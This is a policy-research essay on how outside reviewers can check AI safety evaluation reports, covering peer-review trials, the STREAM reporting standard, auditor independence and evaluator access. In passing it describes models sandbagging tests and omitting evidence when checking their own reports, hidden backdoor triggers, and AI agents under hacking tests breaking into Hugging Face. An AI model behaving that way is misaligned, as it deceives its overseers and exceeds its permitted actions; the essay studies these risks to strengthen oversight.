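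A course for reviewers could use old evaluation reports with errors added deliberately. In one exercise, the instructor might remove the model's search tool, put wrong answers in the marking guide and replace the final model's score with an earlier version's. Trainees would write their objections, see the same day which errors they had missed, and start on another report the next morning. This would provide the prompt feedback and repeated practice that Houry and colleagues found lacking at journals. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes testing journal reviewers on practice manuscripts. Some reports should be sound, so that trainees also learn when not to object.

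None of the journal trials tested anything like this, so they can't show that it would work. The most intensive training at the *BMJ* lasted one day, and the mentoring trial involved only a few conversations. The reviewers were also working from finished papers and could not question the authors or rerun the study.

Training could help reviewers of AI safety evaluations even less than it helped reviewers in the journal trials. Peerspectives students who had never reviewed a paper improved by 0.43 points, while those who had reviewed before improved by 0.22. A professional evaluator starts with more experience than either group. With three months to study a report, they may also find, without training, much of what a course would have taught them to look for.

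Because there are few reviewers, longer training is affordable, but its effect is hard to test. Suppose a trial has ten trained and ten untrained reviewers, and each reads one report with nine seeded errors. Suppose also that the number of errors found has a standard deviation of 1.5 between reviewers, which is roughly what the *BMJ* results imply. The 95% interval for the effect of training would then extend about 1.4 errors either side of the estimate. If training helped reviewers find one more error, as it did at first at the *BMJ*, the result could easily look like no effect. Researchers could narrow the interval by having each person review several seeded reports, but at several weeks per report, that would take most of a year.

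## Checklists, specialist reviewers and AI assistance

An organiser who can't spend a year testing a training course can change the review process instead. In trials, some journals have added a statistician to the usual reviewers or sent reviewers a checklist. A large AI conference has tried giving reviewers comments from a language model. Most training trials rated the reviews, but the journal trials rated the paper after review, which is closer to what an editor cares about.

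### A statistician or a checklist

Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested a specialist reviewer and a checklist at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. The researchers randomly assigned each paper to also get a statistical reviewer, a checklist, both or neither. For the checklist, they sent the clinical reviewers a letter suggesting reporting guidelines, which list the facts a paper should give, such as how the sample size was chosen. Two evaluators who didn't know which group each paper was in scored 115 papers before and after review. They rated 36 items from 1 to 5, for a total between 36 and 180.

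Adding a statistician raised the total score by 5.5 points (95% interval 4.3 to 6.7), while suggesting guidelines raised it by 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1). The gain from adding a statistician was modest relative to the average starting score of 84.5, but it roughly doubled the improvement during review, since papers reviewed without a statistician improved by only about 4.6 points.

Papers reviewed by a statistician had three reviewers instead of two, so some of the gain may have come from the extra reader. The largest improvements were in statistical methods, clear reporting of results and study design, which suggests that the statistician's knowledge mattered. Organisation and style also improved, which any careful reader might have helped with.

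Bruce and colleagues combined this trial with an earlier one and found that a statistical reviewer improved the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98). This effect is far larger than those they found for masking or signed reviews, though those were effects on the quality of the review rather than the paper. One team ran both trials at a single journal, and the combined analysis covered only 105 manuscripts.

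### Giving someone the job of checking

The guidelines may have failed because the letter only suggested using them. The researchers didn't ask reviewers whether they had. Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, therefore had a senior statistician check each paper against the relevant guideline and write to its authors about anything missing. This took a little over an hour per paper and produced an average of 13.5 requests. In one request, the statistician asked why the authors had chosen certain cutoffs and whether they had done so in advance, which is also a good question for AI developers.

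The trial covered 92 papers. Overall quality improved in 43% of those assigned to the extra review and 20% of the others. The average gain was 0.25 points on a five-point scale, with an interval (−0.05 to 0.54) that just includes zero. Authors followed the statistician's requests less fully than ordinary reviewers' comments, which Cobo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of meeting high standards once a study is nearly finished. For example, authors can't plan a sample size afterwards, whereas AI developers can often rerun a test, provided the request arrives early enough.

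A later trial at *BMJ Open* had a clearer result. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 24 manuscripts about clinical trials into two groups. For one group, a researcher who knew the reporting guideline well checked eight important items and sent the authors specific requests. After revision, these manuscripts adequately reported 1.43 more of the eight items than the other group's did (0.31 to 2.58). The check took 87 minutes on average. The trial was tiny, and the journal rejected six manuscripts before revision, so the researchers had to estimate those manuscripts' final scores.

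All 24 sets of authors had already submitted a completed checklist for the same guideline, but their initial manuscripts adequately reported only about 4.6 of the eight items. A developer that fills in its own checklist may likewise believe it has reported something that a reader can't find.

Asking ordinary reviewers to check is cheaper, but it doesn't seem to work. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports the two trials behind the first row of Cochrane's table on training. In the first, editorial offices at seven journals emailed reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items and asked them to check each one. The 243 published papers adequately reported 69.3% of the items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they hadn't. In the second trial, which covered 178 published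 plans for clinical trials, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. The confidence intervals rule out gains of more than about eight percentage points in the first trial and six in the second.

Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers may not want another task, and may know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. They add that reviewers may have asked for the missing facts and been ignored. They also cite a similar failure by Jones and colleagues, who gave reviewers each study's preregistered definition of its main outcome. The published papers matched those definitions no better than before. Registering a cutoff for an AI test might fail in the same way if the reviewer only receives the plan. Someone would need the job of comparing the plan with the report, and enough authority to get an answer about any difference.

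That person doesn't have to be senior. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that junior researchers with training and an online checklist tool spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process. The study can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. It proposes that junior reviewers check the reporting first, so that senior reviewers receive a more complete manuscript. An organisation reviewing AI reports could save its few virologists and elicitation experts some time in the same way.

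### What STREAM asks developers to report

The closest thing to a medical reporting guideline for AI safety tests is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, that test chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

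1. The threat that the test is meant to inform.
2. How people built and marked the test.
3. Elicitation, including the exact version of the model and any safeguards active during the test.
4. The model's scores and their uncertainty.
5. A comparison with human performance, or with something else if that isn't feasible.
6. How the developer interpreted the results.

An assessor gives a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The information has to be in the report itself, so a report gets no credit for human expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. A developer can keep dangerous details private if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's confirmation in the report.

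Some of STREAM's criteria concern the pressures around a release: how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, whether there were notable disagreements, and what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

STREAM would help a reader more with some faults in the invented biology test than with others:

| Fault in the invented report | What STREAM asks for | What a reader could work out |
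|---|---|---|
| 20 questions have a wrong answer in the marking guide | How the developer made and checked the guide | Whether the checking was adequate, but not which answers are wrong |
| The model had one attempt and no tools | Elicitation methods and results under other conditions | That the score may be too low and, if there are other results, by how much |
| The automated marker accepted vague answers | Whether anyone compared it with human markers | Whether the developer had looked for this problem |
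| The 50% cutoff relies on virologists' scores | A reason for the cutoff, and whether staff chose it before the test | Enough to dispute the cutoff |
| Nothing covers well-resourced attackers | The threat that each test informs | That a threat is missing, if the reader thinks to look for it |

Even if the marking guide had 20 wrong answers, the developer could receive full marks for that criterion by truthfully reporting that one expert had prepared the guide and another had checked it. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can comply with STREAM even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as it gives reviewers the information they need to see the flaws.

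A high score for completeness could therefore mislead people. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a broader scheme for documenting evaluations of language models, warns that developers may present such scores as evidence that their tests were rigorous. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes another reporting format but says its usefulness still needs to be shown in practice. It recommends measuring both how well readers understand a report and how much work it takes to write. For a safety report, the best such study would count how many seeded errors readers find with and without the extra information.

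### What three reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so Reed and colleagues counted 23. Eight of these were each fully satisfied by at least one report for at least one test, another eight were satisfied only in part, and the remaining seven were not satisfied by any report.

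Reporting on individual tests was less complete than this combined record. The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks. The best results for a single test were 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Developers could fill many of these gaps by copying one another. For example, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no intervals.

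That virology test shows how an omission can hide an error. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59% on the test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify all the correct answers. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the two 59% scores would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

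The o3 report mentioned the single-answer format but didn't warn that the format might be too easy to separate the two models. Without that warning, readers had no reason to doubt the two matching scores. They also couldn't have calculated the nine-point difference from those scores, because it was found only by running the test again. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which had not yet been published, but it could have explained what the easier format meant for the result, as it did when it changed the format of a different test.

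The Gemini report left out human scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how close the model was to an expert. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

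None of the three reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have disproved its conclusion. A reader of the invented biology report who didn't know that the model had only one attempt and no tools couldn't judge whether 42% was close to the model's real ability.

All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably score some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing them. The three reports came out before STREAM and were among the more detailed at the time, so they may not be representative of other companies' reports or of current ones.

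Some of the omissions may also have been deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* puts public benchmark results and a study's limitations in the tier for publication, but reserves in-depth methods and fully specified threats for trusted networks. A checklist that reminds developers what to include won't help if they have decided to withhold it.

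### AI feedback for reviewers

A language model can comment on every review at a conference, which would be impractical for a team of editors. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference with 11,603 submissions. About an hour after a reviewer in the feedback group first submitted a review, comments from a language model appeared, visible only to the reviewer and the programme chairs. Reviewers knew that a model had written the comments, and they could revise their reviews or ignore the feedback. More than 20,000 reviews received feedback.

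The organisers mainly wanted fewer uninformative reviews. The feedback addressed common problems in the reviews, so the trial tested a way of improving reviews rather than an automated search for errors in papers. A reviewer who wrote that "the experiments are weak" might then specify which experiment and why. That would help the authors, but the reviewer might still have missed a mistake in the data. Longer reviews after feedback would be weak evidence of improvement, since the padded reviews from NeurIPS also got higher ratings.

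The timing of the feedback is promising, however, because reviewers got it while they still remembered the paper. Reviewers of AI safety reports could get similar prompts to say which result an objection concerns and whether the objection would change the conclusion. Because each report has only a few reviewers, a colleague could ask these questions instead.

### AI searches for errors

A language model could also read the evaluation report, most obviously to do the tedious checking that journal reviewers don't seem to do when an editor emails them a checklist. It could compare every number in the text with the tables, check that the report names the same version of the tested model throughout, and list each difference between the report and the plan that staff wrote before the test.

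An AI checker's usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises as well as how many errors it finds. Suppose a report contains 400 checkable statements, eight of which are wrong. The checker finds six of the eight but also flags 5% of the 392 correct statements, or about 20, so only six of its 26 warnings are real. At 20 minutes each, a person would need nearly nine hours to investigate them all. That is feasible for a reviewer with three months but not for a journal reviewer with two hours.

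The organiser could run a second checker and investigate only the statements that both flag. If the second is as accurate as the first and the two make mistakes independently, both would flag about 4.5 of the eight errors and only one false alarm. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap, especially if both models came from the same family, so they would share more false alarms.

Neither count shows whether the checker finds the errors that could change the release decision. Of the eight errors, the six it finds might be misprints, and the two it misses might be the weak elicitation and the missing attacker. A test of an AI checker should therefore report results separately for errors that could change the decision.

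### A developer's own model as the checker

A developer would find it convenient to review an unpublished report with its own model, because the report would never leave the company. But if the model helped write the marking guide for the biology test, it may well approve the same wrong answers when it checks the guide. A model may also favour text from its own model family when grading. If the report concerns deception or sandbagging, using the model under test is circular, because a model that hid its abilities during the test could also leave the evidence out of its review.

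The company also controls the instructions, so staff could run the check ten times with different prompts and show the board only the run with the fewest objections. An outside reviewer would need a record of every run of the check, as well as every run of the tests.

An open model from another organisation avoids some of these problems. The developer can run it on its own computers without sending the report to a competitor. Whichever model the developer uses, a person can investigate its objections and decide whether they are right. If the model raises no objections, nobody can tell whether the report is sound or the model missed something, so the absence of objections shouldn't count as a completed review.

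Deliberately adding errors to a report would show whether a developer's model is worse at checking it than an outside model. Suppose ten of the added errors make the tested model look safer than it is and ten make it look more dangerous. The developer's model finds four of the first kind and eight of the second, while an outside model finds six of each. Both find 12 of the 20, but the developer's model misses more of the errors that could lead to a dangerous model being approved.

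## Independence and access: who chooses, pays and informs the outside reviewer

A reviewer who finds an error may decide not to report it, especially if the company under review pays the fee and will choose the next reviewer. Economists have tested how much these incentives affect reporting in a very different field, pollution audits in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to be audited yearly by outside specialists. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, they could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban anyone who filed false reports.

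Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to a two-year scheme with four changes:

1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
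3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

The other factories reported paying their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average. A full audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, which means many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

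Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories that had kept the usual practice, without warning the auditors. The engineers found 56% of readings within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 29 percentage points more. Under the new arrangement the gap shrank to about five points, a fall of 81%. Readings of dust from factory boilers show how the auditors had been cheating. Most of their figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention:

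| Share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

As the second row shows, the new arrangement did not end false reporting.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with the new arrangement. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, though that could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think this pattern arose because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme polluters severely. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest reports therefore seem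 to have reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### Better incentives for the same auditors

Differences in auditors' skill are unlikely to explain the result. Nine audit firms worked under both arrangements in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements and found that the share of readings within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at factories under the new one. A stricter comparison, which also used the repeat readings, gave a result in the same direction but with less certainty. Apparently, these firms could already measure pollution properly. If the same is true of AI reviewers, recruiting better-qualified ones won't help much while the terms they work under reward leniency.

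The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the scheme got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the changes would fail on their own. Factories could still look for a lenient auditor if a central fund paid auditors but did not assign them at random, and auditors could take higher fees and go on inventing figures if nobody repeated their readings. A common fund to pay AI reviewers would therefore be a weaker reform than the one in Gujarat unless someone else also chose the reviewers and checked their work.

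We also can't learn from the experiment about reviewers who want to find errors but don't know how. Measuring smoke is routine work, but a reviewer who knew no virology would miss the 20 wrong answers in the invented developer's marking guide, even if well paid and randomly assigned. Random assignment could make this worse, because a specialist in hacking might be given a biology report. Gujarat had more than 30 certified firms that all did the same job, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business, which is probably true of AI.

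The dishonesty in Gujarat was also cruder than what we should expect from reviewers of AI safety reports. A reviewer who depends on a developer's goodwill is more likely to soften a sentence or leave out a doubt than to invent a score. The experiment can't show how much less often this would happen with better incentives, because repeating a measurement doesn't reveal a doubt the reviewer left out.

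Repeat checks would be useful for test results, though. Suppose an outside organisation runs ten tests on a model and plays down two of the results. If a second organisation repeats two of the ten tests, chosen at random, it has a 38% chance of repeating at least one whose result was played down. If the first organisation does this in three reports and each is checked the same way, the chance of catching it at least once is 76%. The developer would have to give the second organisation the same access as the first.

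### Payment, confidentiality and approval

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its agreements with outside assessors. It offers all of them compensation, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results. This rules out the simplest form of corruption in Gujarat, where a factory could pay for a favourable report. But OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time, and even unpaid assessors need an invitation to test an unreleased model.

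The extracts define confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models and their outputs, the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement. One extract lets assessors publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI has approved it in writing. Another lifts most restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on versions that OpenAI has already released publicly.

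OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and to check facts. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that appeared after such a review, so the approval rule doesn't stop all publication. But it could still make the published reports more favourable overall than the full set. If assessors write six favourable reports and four critical ones, and a company approves all the favourable ones but only two of the critical ones, readers see eight accurate reports, of which 75% are favourable, when the true figure is 60%. Even if the company never refuses anything, assessors may leave out a criticism because they expect the company to object to it.

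A company can check facts without having the final say. It could send corrections to the reviewer, who would decide which to accept, and it could remove trade secrets but not block the conclusion. METR's agreements with the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* gave them no right to approve the industry-wide report, whereas earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. METR considers this change a meaningful improvement but says the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

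METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show how an outside reviewer can help readers when a company keeps some of its evidence secret. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. For a different report, on the risks of automated AI research, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what METR had seen: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence, so readers know what they have to take on trust. A reviewer who has read the missing passages can also tell readers whether those passages would change the conclusion, without revealing their contents.

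In an appendix, METR described how it carried out the sabotage review. Under the OpenAI extracts, an assessor would need permission to describe the terms of its agreement. It is strange to keep these terms secret, since readers need them to judge how independent a review was, and publishing them would not help anyone copy or attack a model.

### What restricted access hides

An honest reviewer can report only what the developer gives them enough access to find. Charnock and colleagues divide this access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time.

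They distinguish three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes also see the model's written reasoning or the answers of a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change the model's internal activity and fully control its further training.

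Black-box testing can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who tries the prompt 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing that answer. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities could calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear, but would need to know which answer to check. White-box access may help reveal sandbagging, because evaluators can look for signs of it in the model's internal activity as well as its answers. As of January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for these methods comes from open models.

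A reviewer needs information about the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Without the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, an evaluator may mistake an instruction not to answer for a lack of ability. Without full records of the internal tests, outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but it would be true even if both sets of tests had the same flaw.

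Evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't build new tests, adapt their tools to the model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. As a result, they are most likely to miss abilities that are new or hard to elicit, which the developer's own staff could also most easily miss.

In the invented biology test, each limit would hide something different:

| Limit on the reviewer | What the reviewer can't do | What the reviewer could miss |
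|---|---|---|
| Only the public model, after release | Turn off the safeguards or test before the release decision | Knowledge that the model has but refuses to share |
| Prompts and answers only | Retrain the model or examine its internal activity | Questions the model got wrong on purpose |
| No marking guide or test records | Compare the marks with the answers | The 20 wrong answers in the guide and the six vague answers that got credit |
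| One week | Build better tools and rerun the test | Many of the 18 extra answers the model could get right with a search tool and room to reason |

Generous access of one kind only partly makes up for a lack of another. An evaluator with three days can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal records. Access to the model's probabilities does save time, because evaluators need fewer runs to get a precise estimate. But some faults, such as a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, are very hard to find through prompts alone, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

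Charnock and colleagues base these judgements on published research, current practice and discussions with experts. They did not give evaluators different levels of access to the same model and count what each group found.

### An investigation that gained access as it went on

A case from August 2026 comes closer to such a comparison, because the investigators' access grew while they worked. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research come to its offices to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms.

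The plan was for two days on site. The investigators first worked with about 285 records of individual agents' actions, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can easily miss agents that took part in other ways. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days, and let them run much more analysis at once. According to METR (2026), the last visit, on August 15 and 16, was meant to fill gaps the investigators had identified in their second report. For that visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 records, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board.

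The investigators checked the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. A report published after the first two days would have been less accurate, through no lack of skill or honesty on the investigators' part.

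OpenAI also set the dates the investigation would cover, and the agreement restricted it to seven questions. The agreement excluded the questions of whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general account of its scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues therefore state at the top that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers still can't see what is missing, but they have the investigators' word on whether it matters. Other reviewers could easily include a similar statement. The extra visits are harder to rely on, because they depended on OpenAI choosing to invite the investigators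 back.

### Developers' reasons for limits

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who see a model's probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, such as its size. Evaluators who test safeguards end up with a list of ways around them, which would be valuable to an attacker. An evaluator who works with several developers could also accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

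Most of these risks have familiar remedies. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run agreed kinds of analysis through an interface. It can give them temporary accounts, show them only what they need and record which files they open. It can keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room at its offices. Some newer tools, such as secure enclaves, aren't ready for routine use. These protected computing environments let evaluators study a model without exposing secrets, but everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

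The demand on staff time is harder to avoid, since employees have to set up these precautions and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each review and using common standards, so that the two sides don't have to renegotiate every detail. They think companies could already offer grey-box access together with a detailed account of their test methods. Developers have offered outsiders several parts of this proposal separately, including further training and access to probabilities. This makes the proposal plausible, but doesn't show that a company could provide everything at once in the weeks before a release.

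A longer review creates another problem, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before its release. After four weeks, an evaluator may have tested a version that differs from the one the public gets. The evaluator could do most of the work on an early version, then repeat on the final version the few tests that matter most for the decision. This would take less time than a full second review and would also show whether the late changes had made the model more capable.

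None of these concerns justifies letting the developer control what a reviewer concludes. A company can keep the size of its model secret and still let the reviewer write that the model had only one attempt at each question.

### What developers have agreed to provide

The most detailed commitments on access are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. At least 20 business days counts as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week.

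The Code does not spell out what "appropriate" access to a model means. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to three levels:

| Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards and the model's written reasoning | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, a summary of internal tests and details of the safeguards |
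| State of the art | Grey-box | A detailed description of internal test methods as well |
| More innovative | White-box | Full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data as well |

They regard the first level as the minimum for signatories, but accept that others may read the Code differently. A developer could therefore sign the Code and still disagree with its evaluators about what they should see. The Code also lets the developer appoint the evaluators, so it supports access more than independence.

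The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard similarly calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is supposed to be testing. The Forum also recommends letting evaluators train a model further if its users will be able to. Evaluators can cite these provisions when negotiating access, but the right amount still depends on the question, so a developer that sets a narrow question can justify narrow access.

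Embedded evaluators, like those at Anthropic and in OpenAI's pilot, get much more access. But both programmes admit only evaluators the company agrees to, and an evaluator whose organisation relies on that access has more to lose by offending the company.

Embedded evaluators also spend months alongside the people whose work they judge. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became more accurate when their incentives changed, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory.

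A developer could give evaluators the deep access of an embedded programme but let an outside body choose them. The developer might agree on a list of organisations that meet its security requirements, and the outside body would then choose from the list and set the length of the contract. A second organisation from the list could repeat a sample of the tests. The developer would still have some influence through the list, but it could no longer replace an evaluator for writing a critical report.

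## What outside review before release has caught

None of the best-documented pre-release reviews clearly shows outsiders catching an error that a completed internal review had missed. Outsiders have prompted a developer to improve its tests and have produced evidence that the developer didn't have. But they usually commented while the developer was still working, or tested the model without checking the developer's own results. The review of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best documented.

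### The review of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model until it reached the "High" level of ability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. The company could not withdraw the model or add safeguards once people had downloaded it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained copies of the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to do as well as possible at biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

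OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method. The company gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and tasks, and records of tests on o4-mini, an existing OpenAI model that staff had retrained in the same way. The reviewers also had an hour to question the paper's authors.

METR describes the scope as intentionally narrow. Recommendations had to concern elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. OpenAI did not ask METR to assess the model's overall abilities or advise on whether to release it.

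The deadline left no time for anything slow, such as a laboratory trial with novices. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also limited what METR could object to. METR notes that these assumptions excluded, for example, a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the result, which someone else could then develop further. The review therefore could not show whether excluding this case was a mistake.

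### Six urgent requests

METR made 17 recommendations. Seven concerned elicitation, six proposed additional tests, three asked for information and one suggested a safeguard. It marked six as urgent:

| Urgent request | OpenAI's response, according to METR |
|---|---|
| Run more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Fixed an earlier version that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models |
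| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures into which o3, another OpenAI model, had deliberately put errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing effort during the test | Published this for one evaluation |
| State the assumed attacker's skill, computing power and data | Set out these assumptions in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse |
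| Give and justify clear criteria for High capability | Described a "holistic process" and explained why it used ProtocolQA |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed.

Some of the resulting information makes the report much easier to interpret. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. A reader who saw only the zero would badly underestimate what the model knew.

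In biology, using more computation to run several copies of the model and take their most common answer did not raise the score. In hacking, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They think this might be practical for a well-resourced attacker working in private, but would deter one trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

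None of this changed OpenAI's conclusion. Even after training on the faulty procedures, the model did worse than experts at finding such mistakes, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it had not reached High capability. OpenAI did not publish scores from before and after the review, so we can't tell how much the recommendations changed the results.

METR's advice also may not have been the reason for every change. METR links the training on faulty procedures to its recommendation. Wallace and colleagues write that they created this data because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in procedures. Both accounts may be true, since staff could have noticed the gap and METR could have persuaded them to do more about it.

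### Who found the fault in ProtocolQA

ProtocolQA mattered more than the other biology tests because it was the only one of the four on which OpenAI's model o3 had not beaten the experts. The model was also close to the High threshold, so a fault in ProtocolQA could have affected whether OpenAI treated a similar model as High.

METR's brief account of the fault does not explain what was wrong with the earlier version or who noticed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) doesn't mention a faulty version. In its appendix, OpenAI says it responded to the request for more checks by confirming that the model never refused and by adding more training data and a new test. Elsewhere in the appendix, it says it reran o3 on ProtocolQA with certain websites blocked, to make the comparison consistent.

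The blocked websites suggest one possible explanation, which is that o3 looked up the correct procedures online in an earlier test and so scored too high. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, so a model with web access could do this. That would fit METR's description, but neither organisation says it happened.

METR's request may have led OpenAI's staff to find the fault, or they may have already known about it or discovered it while working on something else. So much depended on the test that METR had reason to ask for checks even if it had found nothing wrong.

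An inflated score usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but o3's could have made gpt-oss look safer, because OpenAI's case relied partly on gpt-oss doing worse than o3. Suppose web searches had raised o3's score from 38% to 46%, while gpt-oss scored 36% without such help. The gap would appear to be ten points when it was really two.

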